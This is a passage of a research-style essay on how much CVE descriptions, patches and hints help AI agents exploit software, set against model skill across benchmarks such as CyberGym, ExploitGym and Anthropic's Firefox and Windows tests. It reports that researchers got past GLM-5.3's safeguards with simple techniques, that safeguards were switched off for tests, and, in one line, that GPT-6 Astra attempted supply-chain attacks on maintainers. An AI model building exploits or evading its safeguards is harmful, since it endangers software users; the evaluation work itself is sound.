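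Costs give another rough measure of a description's value. The team's successes cost $24.40 each in model fees, compared with $8.80 for the April agent, which had descriptions. The two sets of flaws share only four members, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a description saves roughly $15 per exploit for a GPT-4 agent that could succeed without one. For alf.io, spending more did not help, at least within five attempts.

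### Exploits from patches in 2008

People were turning public information into attacks automatically long before language models could do it. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, asked whether a program could produce an exploit from nothing but a piece of software and its patched version. They wrote the old version as P and the patched version as P′. A safety policy, φ, classifies each run as safe or unsafe. The task is to find an input x such that

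φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe.

Anthropic's researchers used nearly the same test for their Firefox proofs of concept in 2026.

The approach works because programmers often fix a flaw by adding a check that rejects dangerous input. If a new version of a form starts refusing names longer than 100 characters, the old version probably had trouble with long names. The added check therefore shows where the flaw is and what triggers it. Brumley and colleagues built a system that compared the two versions to find the new check, then used a mathematical solver to compute an input that would fail it.

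They tried this on five Microsoft programs and got a result for each, taking from under 30 seconds to a little over six minutes. To their knowledge, three of the five flaws had no public exploit. Rohlf's objection to the 2024 experiment doesn't apply here, because the system had no exploit to copy and no way to search for one.

However, the paper defines "exploit" broadly, as any input that breaks the safety policy. Of the five exploits, one could read protected files and one froze the whole machine. The other three at first only crashed a program, although the researchers say they could take control in those cases by repeating the attack. The system also handled only flaws that a patch had fixed by adding a check, not those fixed by making more room for long inputs.

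The month before a paper on automatically generating exploits from patches appeared, the security firm Errata Security called its claims overstated in a blog post, *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008). The blogger counted five steps from a patch to a working exploit and wrote that the paper's system automated the quickest one. In the blogger's experience, the hardest step was getting an input through the rest of the software to the flawed function, and gaining control after that could take several more days.

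The blogger still worried about patches, because skilled people already worked from them by hand. For a major flaw, Errata Security expected somebody to have a working exploit within 24 hours. In the post's example, the discoverers of the flaw behind the Blaster worm refused to publish any details. The blogger needed those details to build a detection system, so he or she compared the patched and unpatched software and made a proof of concept.

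In both 2008 and 2024, public information gave the location of a flaw and part of the method for exploiting it. Brumley and colleagues supplied the rest with about 37,500 lines of specialised analysis code that could do only this job. The 2024 agent used 91 lines of code, a general-purpose model and the web. Unlike the 2008 system, a language model can also start from an English sentence.

### A rumour about a web library

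A separate test in August 2026 covered the weakest kind of information in the table. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer science professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, released a fix for cohttp, an OCaml library for web software. The flaw was a path traversal, which lets a visitor request files outside the folder a website is meant to share. A user had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable model and reported it privately.

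Before studying the proposed patch in detail, Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, asked an AI agent to look for problems in how the affected code handled file paths. Claude Fable refused on security grounds, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws. The agent then took less than a minute to produce a working exploit against a test server on Madhavapeddy's own machine.

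Madhavapeddy next posted the fix publicly for other developers to review. About ten minutes later, his own website's logs showed probes for the same kind of flaw. He concluded that automated watchers were reading public code changes and that embargoes no longer protect users. Madhavapeddy (2026) wrote in a social media post the next day that "the fix is less important than the knowledge of its existence".

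The agent received the affected code and the kind of flaw, so it had the location and was missing only the method. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, shortened this to "a mere rumor", which understates what the agent had. There was also no comparison run. An agent with the same code and no hint might have found the same flaws, and an agent with a false rumour might have found something else, since many programs have more than one flaw.

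The patch was already public when the probes arrived, so whoever sent them could have worked from it rather than from a description. The probes might also have been a coincidence, because scanners try path traversal on public websites all the time. Madhavapeddy reports that they matched the exact pattern of the flaw, but gives no figure for how often such probes arrived on an ordinary day.

Even so, the claim that a small hint is enough is plausible, because each bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question) halves the number of places left to search. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic says it found a heap of Firefox security flaws*, Anthropic's model scanned almost 6,000 files of Firefox code in early 2026. Naming one file out of 6,000 takes log₂ 6,000 ≈ 12.6 bits, so 13 yes-or-no answers are enough. If each file has 50 functions (a made-up but reasonable number), picking out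 a single function takes 19 bits. Choosing among eight kinds of attack adds three, for a total of 22 bits, which is fewer than the 24 that computers normally use to store three letters of English text.

Pointing to a flaw in a small library like cohttp takes even fewer bits of information. Because a pointer is so small, it is very hard to keep secret during an embargo. Madhavapeddy mentions that a question on a mailing list or an odd code change could give it away. An advisory that is useful to defenders will almost always contain a few bits of this information, even if its writers carefully leave out the method of attack.

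The pointer contains nothing that an attacker couldn't discover from the source code, but it reduces the searching needed. Anthropic, for example, searched for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a passage quoted by the forum commenter johnfn, the company reports that a thousand runs of its Claude Mythos Preview model cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most critical flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. A hint identifying it would have needed ten bits of information and could have saved up to $19,950. This is an upper bound, because the other runs found several dozen more problems and a second run on the right file might have missed the flaw.

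A pointer therefore helps an attacker less as searching takes less effort. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, says the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). About three-quarters of the recent reports contained something that needed attention. If that many people can find real flaws in one project within a month, an attacker may not need to wait for a rumour of one.

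## How much the information matters as models grow stronger

Stronger models can search a program more efficiently, so a description of a flaw should save them less work than it saved GPT-4 in 2024. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by keeping the flaws the same and changing only what the agent reads, with hints that range from two sentences to a complete repaired program. In these tests, a description or similar hint at most tripled the success rate, compared with a 13-fold increase for GPT-4 in 2024. The newer tests also use different tasks and measures of success, so the smaller increase doesn't prove that information has become less important.

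### Agents with and without a description

For CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model in three harnesses: a simple loop designed for hacking puzzles, a team of specialist agents like the one their lab built in 2024, and AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that criticises its own plans. Each harness had five attempts at each of the 40 web flaws, both with and without the official description. The paper's introduction gives 13% as the best score with descriptions, but the more detailed results section gives 13% (about five flaws) without descriptions and 25% (ten flaws) with them, still far below the 87% of 2024.

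AutoGPT did better without the descriptions. CVE-Bench counts any attack that reaches one of its eight goals, and AutoGPT sometimes found an easier flaw than the one in the CVE entry. In one payroll program, the entry describes a flaw on an inner page, but AutoGPT broke in through the login form. An agent that follows the description may spend all its steps on the harder flaw. The 2024 experiment accepted only one kind of attack per flaw, so some of its 13-fold gap probably comes from the scoring.

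Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, assembled a much larger test, with 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent has to write a proof of concept that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. The benchmark offers four levels of help:

- Level 0: the source code of the vulnerable version.
- Level 1: the source code and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long.
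- Level 2: all of that, plus a record of a crash that lists the functions and line numbers involved.
- Level 3: all of that, plus the patch and the repaired source code.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% (141 flaws) at level 1. Wang and colleagues report that its success rate was much higher still when it had the crash record and the patch.

The level 1 descriptions are probably more useful than most CVE entries. GPT-4.1 wrote them from the notes that developers had attached to their fixes, and the researchers dropped flaws whose notes lacked details such as the approximate location and the cause. At level 0, the agent may look for any flaw, but it normally scores only if it finds the one that the patch repaired, so the 3.5% understates how often GPT-4.1 could find a flaw of some kind.

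Memorization might explain part of the gain from descriptions. Of the 142 flaws that became public after its knowledge cutoff, GPT-4.1 reproduced five without a description and eight with one. Of the 1,365 older flaws, it reproduced about 48 without a description and 133 with one, based on the reported percentages. Descriptions helped more on flaws that could have been in the training data, which would be expected if they helped the model retrieve memorized material. But five and eight are too few to establish this, and Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4.1's level 1 scores on older and newer flaws.

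Small models show more clearly what a description leaves for the model to work out. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, ran 12 configurations of open-weight Qwen models, all small enough for a single graphics card, on ten CyberGym tasks at level 1. In almost every run they examined, including the failures, the description was enough for the model to name the right function and understand the mistake in it. The failed runs got stuck on building an input that would reach the function and trigger the flaw, which depended on the model's own skill.

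### What happens when the description is wrong

CyberGym also unintentionally tests agents on bad information. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 tasks and judged the materials for 338 (22.4%) inconsistent. In 205 of these, a flaw that fits the description remains in the supposedly repaired version, so a good answer can crash both versions and score nothing. In another 110, the description and the patch both concern a different flaw from the one in the crash record. The remaining 23 have a misleading description or an unrelated patch.

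Ding and Wu then examined a complete level 1 run by GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It passed 85.3% of the tasks, but only 78.8% when counting only inputs shown to trigger the intended flaw. For example, the intended flaw in HarfBuzz, a program that arranges text on screen, was in the code that reads one kind of font table. GLM-5.3 crashed a different part of the program and passed because the repaired version also fixed that crash.

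GLM-5.3 passed 64% of the 110 tasks whose descriptions covered the wrong flaw, compared with 90% of the tasks without inconsistencies. Of its 70 passes on the mismatched tasks, 28 triggered something other than the intended flaw, so the model reproduced the right flaw in up to 42 tasks after reading about another one. The wrong descriptions evidently lowered the pass rate, but a strong model could often succeed anyway, perhaps by reading the code around the place the description mentioned.

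This evidence has two weaknesses. The mismatched tasks may be harder than the others, and language models did much of the judging. Two runs of a DeepSeek model labeled the tasks, and human experts settled the 107 disagreements. A blind check of 90 tasks on which the runs had agreed changed only two labels. Nobody has independently checked the verdicts on which flaw each input triggered.

About 8% of CyberGym's descriptions mislead the agent, so the difference in results between levels 0 and 1 probably understates what an accurate description is worth. At level 2, the agent gets the crash record and can notice when the description is wrong. Some of the crash record's benefit may therefore come from correcting bad descriptions.

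### Where to look and what to try

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave agents different hints about 110 flaws in 15 web applications to separate the value of knowing where a flaw is from the value of knowing what kind it is. At level 0, the agent gets only the site's address. Level 1 adds a list of the pages with flaws, and level 2 adds the kind of flaw on each page. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex harness, exploited an average of 16.1% of the flaws at level 0 and 33.0% at level 2.

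Most of the six systems in the study gained more from the list of pages than from the kinds of flaw. The largest gain from the list alone was 21.8 percentage points, more than GPT-5.5 gained from both hints together. Adding the kind of flaw to the list brought smaller and less consistent improvements. The main difficulty for the 2026 systems was reaching the right page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, thought GPT-4 failed without descriptions because it committed to one kind of attack.

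Liu and colleagues also built eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, where an agent has to break into one machine and use it to reach others. The hints are different here. Level 0 gives the address of the entry point, level 1 adds a map of the network, and level 2 also identifies weaknesses, such as specific CVEs or the location of leaked passwords. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 31.7% at level 0 to 46.3% at level 2.

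The map alone barely helped several of the AI systems, which still had to work out which machine to attack and how one break-in could lead to the next. Even when given specific weaknesses, GPT-5.5 failed on more than half of the targets. In one network, agents working without hints broke into the company's wiki but did not search it properly for the passwords that would have let them go further. An agent with a list of known flaws still has to do that kind of planning, because each entry describes one weakness and the attack needs several in the right order.

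### A description compared with a patched program

Many companies distribute their software only as machine code, without the source code. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could attack such programs by comparing the old and patched versions, much as Brumley and colleagues' system did in 2008. Each of the 100 tasks supplies both versions but no description. GPT-5.6 in Codex produced a valid crash in 88 tasks and a working exploit in 20.

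In one follow-up experiment, the researchers added descriptions to 50 of the tasks. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, improved from 64% to 70% on crashes and from no exploits to one. GPT-5.6 went from 90% to 86% on crashes and from 24% to 20% on exploits. Each change is three tasks or fewer, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

Another experiment tested how much access to the patched program helped on 20 tasks. With only the vulnerable version, GPT-5.6 produced a valid crash in 11 tasks (55%) and an exploit in two (10%). With both versions, it produced a valid crash in 18 (90%) and an exploit in five (25%), and the average cost per task fell from $36.59 to $31.42.

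The two experiments had different starting points, so the larger gain from patches doesn't show that patches are much more useful than descriptions. Agents that received a description already had the patched program and could therefore find the flaw by comparing the versions. The description mostly repeated what they could find that way. GPT-5.6 was also already at 90%, which left little room for improvement. The agent with only the vulnerable program had no hints. A fair comparison would also need runs with a description and no patched program.

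The patched program also let agents check their answers. A crash counted only if the patched version survived the same input, and an agent with both versions could test this before submitting, while an agent with only a description of the flaw could not. Some of the jump from 55% to 90% may come from this checking rather than from a better idea of where the flaw was.

The jump in crashes is fairly convincing. If the patched program made no difference, a gap this large would appear in between 1 in 15 and 1 in 64 experiments, depending on how many tasks produced a crash only without it. The rise from two exploits to five is much less certain. Results also vary a lot from run to run. Across 20 tasks run three times each, a single GPT-5.6 run produced a valid crash 68% of the time on average, but at least one of the three runs did so on 90% of the tasks.

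The records of the successful attacks support the view that patches helped with exploits too. Wijayadi and colleagues read all 26 successful exploits from their main experiment, by GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In 17 of them, the patch had pointed the agent to the flaw it went on to exploit. In seven others, the patch influenced the search less directly. In four of those seven, GPT-5.6 decided that the repaired flaw was too weak to attack and looked for a better one in the old version. Reproducing the flaw in the advisory would have failed in these four cases, so the model's judgment about what was exploitable mattered as much as the information.

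### Attacks on flaws that nobody had published

The benchmarks so far withhold public information from the agent, but some of it may be in the model's weights. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) uses targets with no public advisory, exploit or fix. Four of its five test environments contain flaws that the researchers had investigated, including some they had reported privately that remained unpatched. The fifth contains their own variant of a communication protocol.

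The researchers gave each attack partial credit between 0 and 1. The average attack scores across seven systems were 0.19, 0.32, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.60 in the five environments. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, at 0.60, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest, at 0.04. Because of the partial credit, a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of the attacks worked, and the averages combine runs with and without hints about where in the source code to look. Still, the better systems made real progress on flaws they could not have looked up.

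In a separate experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the location hints didn't help attackers. Heldt and colleagues could compare seven pairs of runs with and without hints. With hints, one improved, two got worse and four tied, for an average change of about −0.10. GPT-6 Sol averaged only 0.12 across all its attacks, so it mostly failed with or without hints, and not knowing the location may not have been its main obstacle. Seven pairs are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

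GPT-5.5 succeeded on 201 of 209 publicly disclosed memory flaws (96%), for which the attackers also received crash diagnostics. The contrast with the unpublished flaws is striking, but Heldt and colleagues warn that it can't isolate the effect of disclosure because the two collections also differ in difficulty, scoring and choice of models.

Agents have also found unknown flaws in current software. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the latest source code of 431 projects and no other leads. GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22, including four that GPT-4.1 also found. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 found an unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for AI image generation, that lets an attacker write files outside the intended folder.

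The most impressive success without an advisory came in December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network and the hardest the institute had built. In an earlier, easier network, the designers had planted a route for the attacker to find. For Zero Energy, they planted no route and had the network's security design reviewed, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

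GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 of its completed attempts and that an unrelated technical problem stopped the 12th. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

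The conditions favored the attacker because the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The Astra models may also have used public knowledge from their training, since a model's weights can contain thousands of old advisories and guides to common software. But nobody could have given them an advisory for the route they took, because the designers hadn't built in that route.

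OpenAI includes this kind of ability in its definition of "Critical" cyber capability, its most serious rating. A model reaches the threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the threshold, and it found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself.

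### Whether the gap of 2024 has closed

Only comparisons within a row of the table are safe, because the tasks differ so much. For example, crashing a program is easier than exploiting it. Scoring also differs. Fang and Zhu's groups counted a flaw as a success if any of five attempts worked, while Liu and colleagues averaged three runs.

| Study | Model | Task | Less information | More information |
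|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, April 2024 | GPT-4 | Exploit 15 flaws, mostly in web software | 7%, no description | 87%, description |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4o, best harness | Exploit 40 critical web flaws | 13%, no description | 25%, description |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Crash programs with 1,507 known flaws | 3.5%, source code | 9.4%, plus description |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Exploit 110 web flaws | 16.1%, site address | 33.0%, plus pages and kinds of flaw |
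| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Spread through eight networks | 31.7%, entry point | 46.3%, plus map and weaknesses |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | Crash 20 compiled programs | 55%, vulnerable version | 90%, plus patched version |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | Crash 50 compiled programs | 90%, both versions | 86%, plus description |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | Kimi K3 | Crash 50 compiled programs | 64%, both versions | 70%, plus description |
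| Heldt and colleagues | GPT-6 Sol | Attack unpublished flaws, seven pairs of runs | Task instructions only | Score 0.10 lower with location hints |
| AI Security Institute | GPT-6.2 Astra | Break into one hardened network | 12 of 12, no planted route | No comparison |

A hint's value should first rise and then fall as models improve. Let *f* be the chance that an agent finds a flaw without help, and *e* the chance that it can exploit a flaw once found. Without a hint, the agent succeeds with probability *f* × *e*. A hint that reveals only the flaw's location raises *f* to 1, so the success rate becomes *e*, a gain of *e* × (1 − *f*). Weak models, like the nine that failed on every flaw in 2024, gain almost nothing because their *e* is near zero. Very strong models also gain almost nothing, because their *f* is near 1. Models benefit most when they can exploit a flaw but struggle to find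 it.

Under this simple model, dividing the lower success rate by the higher one gives an estimate of *f*. The estimate is 8% for GPT-4 in 2024, 37% for GPT-4.1 in CyberGym, and 49% for GPT-5.5 on web flaws. These figures come from different tasks, so the increase isn't good evidence of steady progress at finding flaws. The GPT-4 figure is also clearly too low, since GPT-4 identified a third of the flaws without descriptions.

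CVE-Bench is the best evidence that the 2024 gap wasn't simply due to a weak generation of models. The same lab tested GPT-4o, released a month after the April 2024 paper, on broadly similar web software, and descriptions only doubled the best score. The models had hardly changed, so most of the difference between the two results probably comes from the choice of flaws, the harnesses and the scoring. The 13-fold gap came from one agent on 15 flaws, and no later study has found that a description makes nearly as large a difference.

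Model strength matters too. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on the Zero Energy network, so its true success rate there is very likely above 78%, and a hint could add at most about 22 percentage points. An advisory would have been almost no use to it there, except perhaps to save time and money. On harder targets, the same model might still need one. GPT-5.6 produced crashes for most compiled programs when it had a patch to study, but for only about half without one.

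Information probably still matters. As models improve, they stop needing help with easy targets, but hints start to help with targets that earlier models couldn't exploit even with a description. To measure this shift, researchers would have to run old and new models on the same flaws at every level of information. A good first test would be to give GPT-5.6 Sol a one-page outline of a route that GPT-6 Astra found on Zero Energy, and see whether it makes up for the gap between the two model generations.

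## The same information given to different models

In the April 2024 experiment, nine other models received the same descriptions as GPT-4 and exploited none of the 15 flaws. Since they all scored zero, the result doesn't show how much skill, or what kind, the task required. By 2026 more models could do at least part of the work, and several groups gave a range of them identical information to see how far each got.

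### Eighteen Firefox patches

Xiao and colleagues tested six of Anthropic's models on 18 security patches that Mozilla shipped in February and March 2026 for SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. Each model worked in a closed Linux environment with a command line and a text editor. It received the code change that repaired the flaw, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of SpiderMonkey from before and after the fix. It did not get the advisory text or the original bug report. The researchers also removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written to confirm the fix, because such a test can be close to a proof of concept.

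The models had no internet access, so Rohlf's objection to the 2024 experiment doesn't apply.

The models first had to turn each patch into a crash. They had three attempts per flaw, each limited to three million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 managed this for two of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11, and Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, for 14. Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes, 13 within 40 minutes, and all 14 in roughly three hours.

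The models then had to turn the crashes into exploits, again with three attempts each. Mythos Preview built eight, the first in just under an hour and all of them in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other two models built none.

Opus 4.8 was close behind Mythos Preview at crashing the program but far behind at exploiting it. Mythos Preview exploited 57% of the flaws for which it had a crash, and Opus 4.8 exploited 18%. Both models could use what the patch revealed about the flaw, but a patch doesn't show how to get from a crash to control of the program.

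Mythos Preview was also more reliable. When the researchers ran 50 attempts per flaw, it produced a crash every time for seven flaws. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

The test used SpiderMonkey by itself, and a real attacker would also have to get past the rest of the browser's protections. But attackers often have plenty of time. For these patches, a median of 19 days passed between the fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and the release that delivered it to users.

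### Twenty-one Windows flaws

Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so attackers have to work from machine code. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026. All could let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. They also came after the knowledge cutoffs of the models tested, so memory is unlikely to explain the results. The researchers don't give the same assurance for the Firefox flaws.

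Each model received roughly what an attacker would have on the day of the patch: the old and new machine code, Microsoft's public list of function names, an automatic reconstruction of the source code, a comparison of the two versions, and the advisory. Each model could run the code it wrote on a Windows machine with no network connection, and scripts reported whether and how the machine crashed.

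The researchers' system graded each submission by rebuilding it from source code and running it from an ordinary account on a fresh machine. A proof of concept had to cause Windows' blue error screen, and an exploit had to raise the account to SYSTEM, the highest level of access. A language model then reran each attack and read the agent's work to exclude cheating and attacks that used a different flaw.

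Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each crashed Windows with 13 of the 21 flaws, Opus 4.8 with 15 and Mythos Preview with 18. Only Mythos Preview gained full control, in eight cases. Its 18 crashes took less than six hours and cost about $2,200 in total. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

The sample is small, but the eight-to-zero result is unlikely to be luck. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 were equally good, all eight flaws on which their results differed would favor the same model in fewer than one in 100 experiments. Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts, when it assembled the main parts of an attack but couldn't combine them, so by that point it had enough information about the flaw.

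Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of the 14 and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. Xiao and colleagues note that these ratings assume human researchers. The ratings therefore depend partly on the skill of whoever is studying the flaw, and they go out of date as that skill improves.

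The study has two main limits. Anthropic tested only its own models, with their safeguards off, and it has a commercial interest in how capable they look. It also did no runs without the patches, so the study measures how much the models differ when given the same information but can't show how much that information helped.

### Starting from a crash

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents even more help. The benchmark has 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the kernel of the Linux operating system. For each one, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it, so it only has to write the exploit. To succeed, the agent has to run code that it has no permission to run and retrieve a secret.

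In the main test, agents had two hours per flaw and the standard defenses were off. AI judges checked whether each successful attack had used the flaw the agent was given. On 58 attacks that human experts had also labeled, one judge agreed with the experts every time and the other agreed 56 times.

The researchers later repeated the successful tasks with the standard defenses on. The last column of the table gives those results.

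| Model | Exploited the flaw supplied, of 898 | Got the secret through any flaw | Exploited the flaw supplied with defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Given the same information, the best model exploited 39 times as many flaws as the worst. In the 2025 and 2026 experiments that kept the model fixed, adding hints at most tripled success. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the choice of model evidently matters a great deal on hard targets.

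Technical skill explains only part of the 39-fold difference. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, refused 23 of the tasks on safety grounds, and GPT-5.4 refused 36. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 partly because it often stopped early after classifying a flaw as not exploitable. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions, and models from different companies ran in different harnesses.

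More time helped only the stronger of two models. When the researchers extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour and finished with 16 exploits, while Mythos Preview kept finding new ones and reached 204.

Models also differ in which flaws they can exploit. Mythos Preview did better overall, but GPT-5.5 exploited 29 flaws that Mythos Preview did not. Each agent had only one attempt per flaw, so luck may explain some of those 29.

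The strongest models sometimes got the secret through a different flaw from the one they were supposed to use. GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of its 210 successes, and Mythos Preview in 69 of its 226. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the supplied one, so the information had still led it to the right area. More rarely, it gave up on the supplied flaw and searched elsewhere in the program.

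ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, covers 41 flaws in V8. Every model gets the same harness, the vulnerable version and the patch. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the models could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview gained full control of V8, on 21 of the 41. One other model on the leaderboard gained full control twice, using a private harness.

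One of those attacks suggests that the model did more than recall published methods. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark, had once discussed the same plan with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out, and according to Lee, no public information existed on that specific technique.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

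If skill is what most attackers lack, it matters who can get a skilled model. A company that keeps its model's weights private can filter requests. With OpenAI's ordinary safety filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in ExploitGym. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove such protections, and nobody can withdraw the model.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, compares open-weight models with the best closed ones. The leading open model in the study is Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short security tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On attacks through simulated networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center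 for AI Standards and Innovation, also found a four-month gap.

GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, at $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models solved every time. In the longer simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

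Those results came before any open-weight model had matched the big jump that Mythos Preview made in April. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at its level would be widely available in six to 12 months. Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3 in August and released the weights two weeks later. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that such models had arrived, because GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. The researchers could also get around its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, but other evidence supports their main point. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 has since built working exploits for Firefox from patches.

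GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview, though. On an index from the research organization Epoch AI that combines results from several security benchmarks, GLM-5.3 scores 160, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models of October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), who report these scores in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some come from only a few tests. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 exploited 130 flaws on ExploitGym with a six-hour limit, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 exploited 247. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

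Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index to estimate the lag, apparently counting back from October. Counting from GLM-5.3's release in late August, as AISI would, makes the lag about five months. For AI capabilities in general, Epoch found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

These figures are for the best open model at the time, and other open models can be much weaker. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in tests by the US and UK governments, the open-weight Kimi K3 gained full control on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20.

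Zhipu AI attributes every gain of GLM-5.3 over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the training done after the base model is finished, in its model card, *GLM-5.3*. Both versions have the same base model, but GLM-5.3 scores more than twice as high on exploitation benchmarks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had let the model practice security tasks in controlled environments. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

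In this case, GLM-5.3 had lacked practice, and getting it changed the model's weights. Practice may also have taught it some new facts, but facts alone are unlikely to account for a doubling.

### What "enough" means

People often summarize the 2024 result as "the information was enough". This can mean at least two things, and people also tend to confuse it with the claim that the information was necessary. Let S(m, i) be the chance that model m exploits a given flaw when it has information i, and S(m, 0) its chance without that information.

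- The information is *enough on its own* if S(m, i) is high for every model.
- It is *enough given existing skill* if, for some particular model, S(m, 0) is low and S(m, i) is high.
- It is *necessary* if S(m, 0) is close to zero for every model, however skilled.

This table sorts some of the results by skill and information.

| | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|
| Model lacks the skill | Failure expected, so researchers seldom test it | Nine models in 2024: 0 of 15 flaws. GLM-5.1 on ExploitGym: 4 of 898 |
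| Model has the skill | GPT-4 in 2024: 1 of 15. GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network: 12 of 12 attempts | GPT-4 in 2024: 13 of 15. Mythos Preview on Windows: full control with 8 of 21 |

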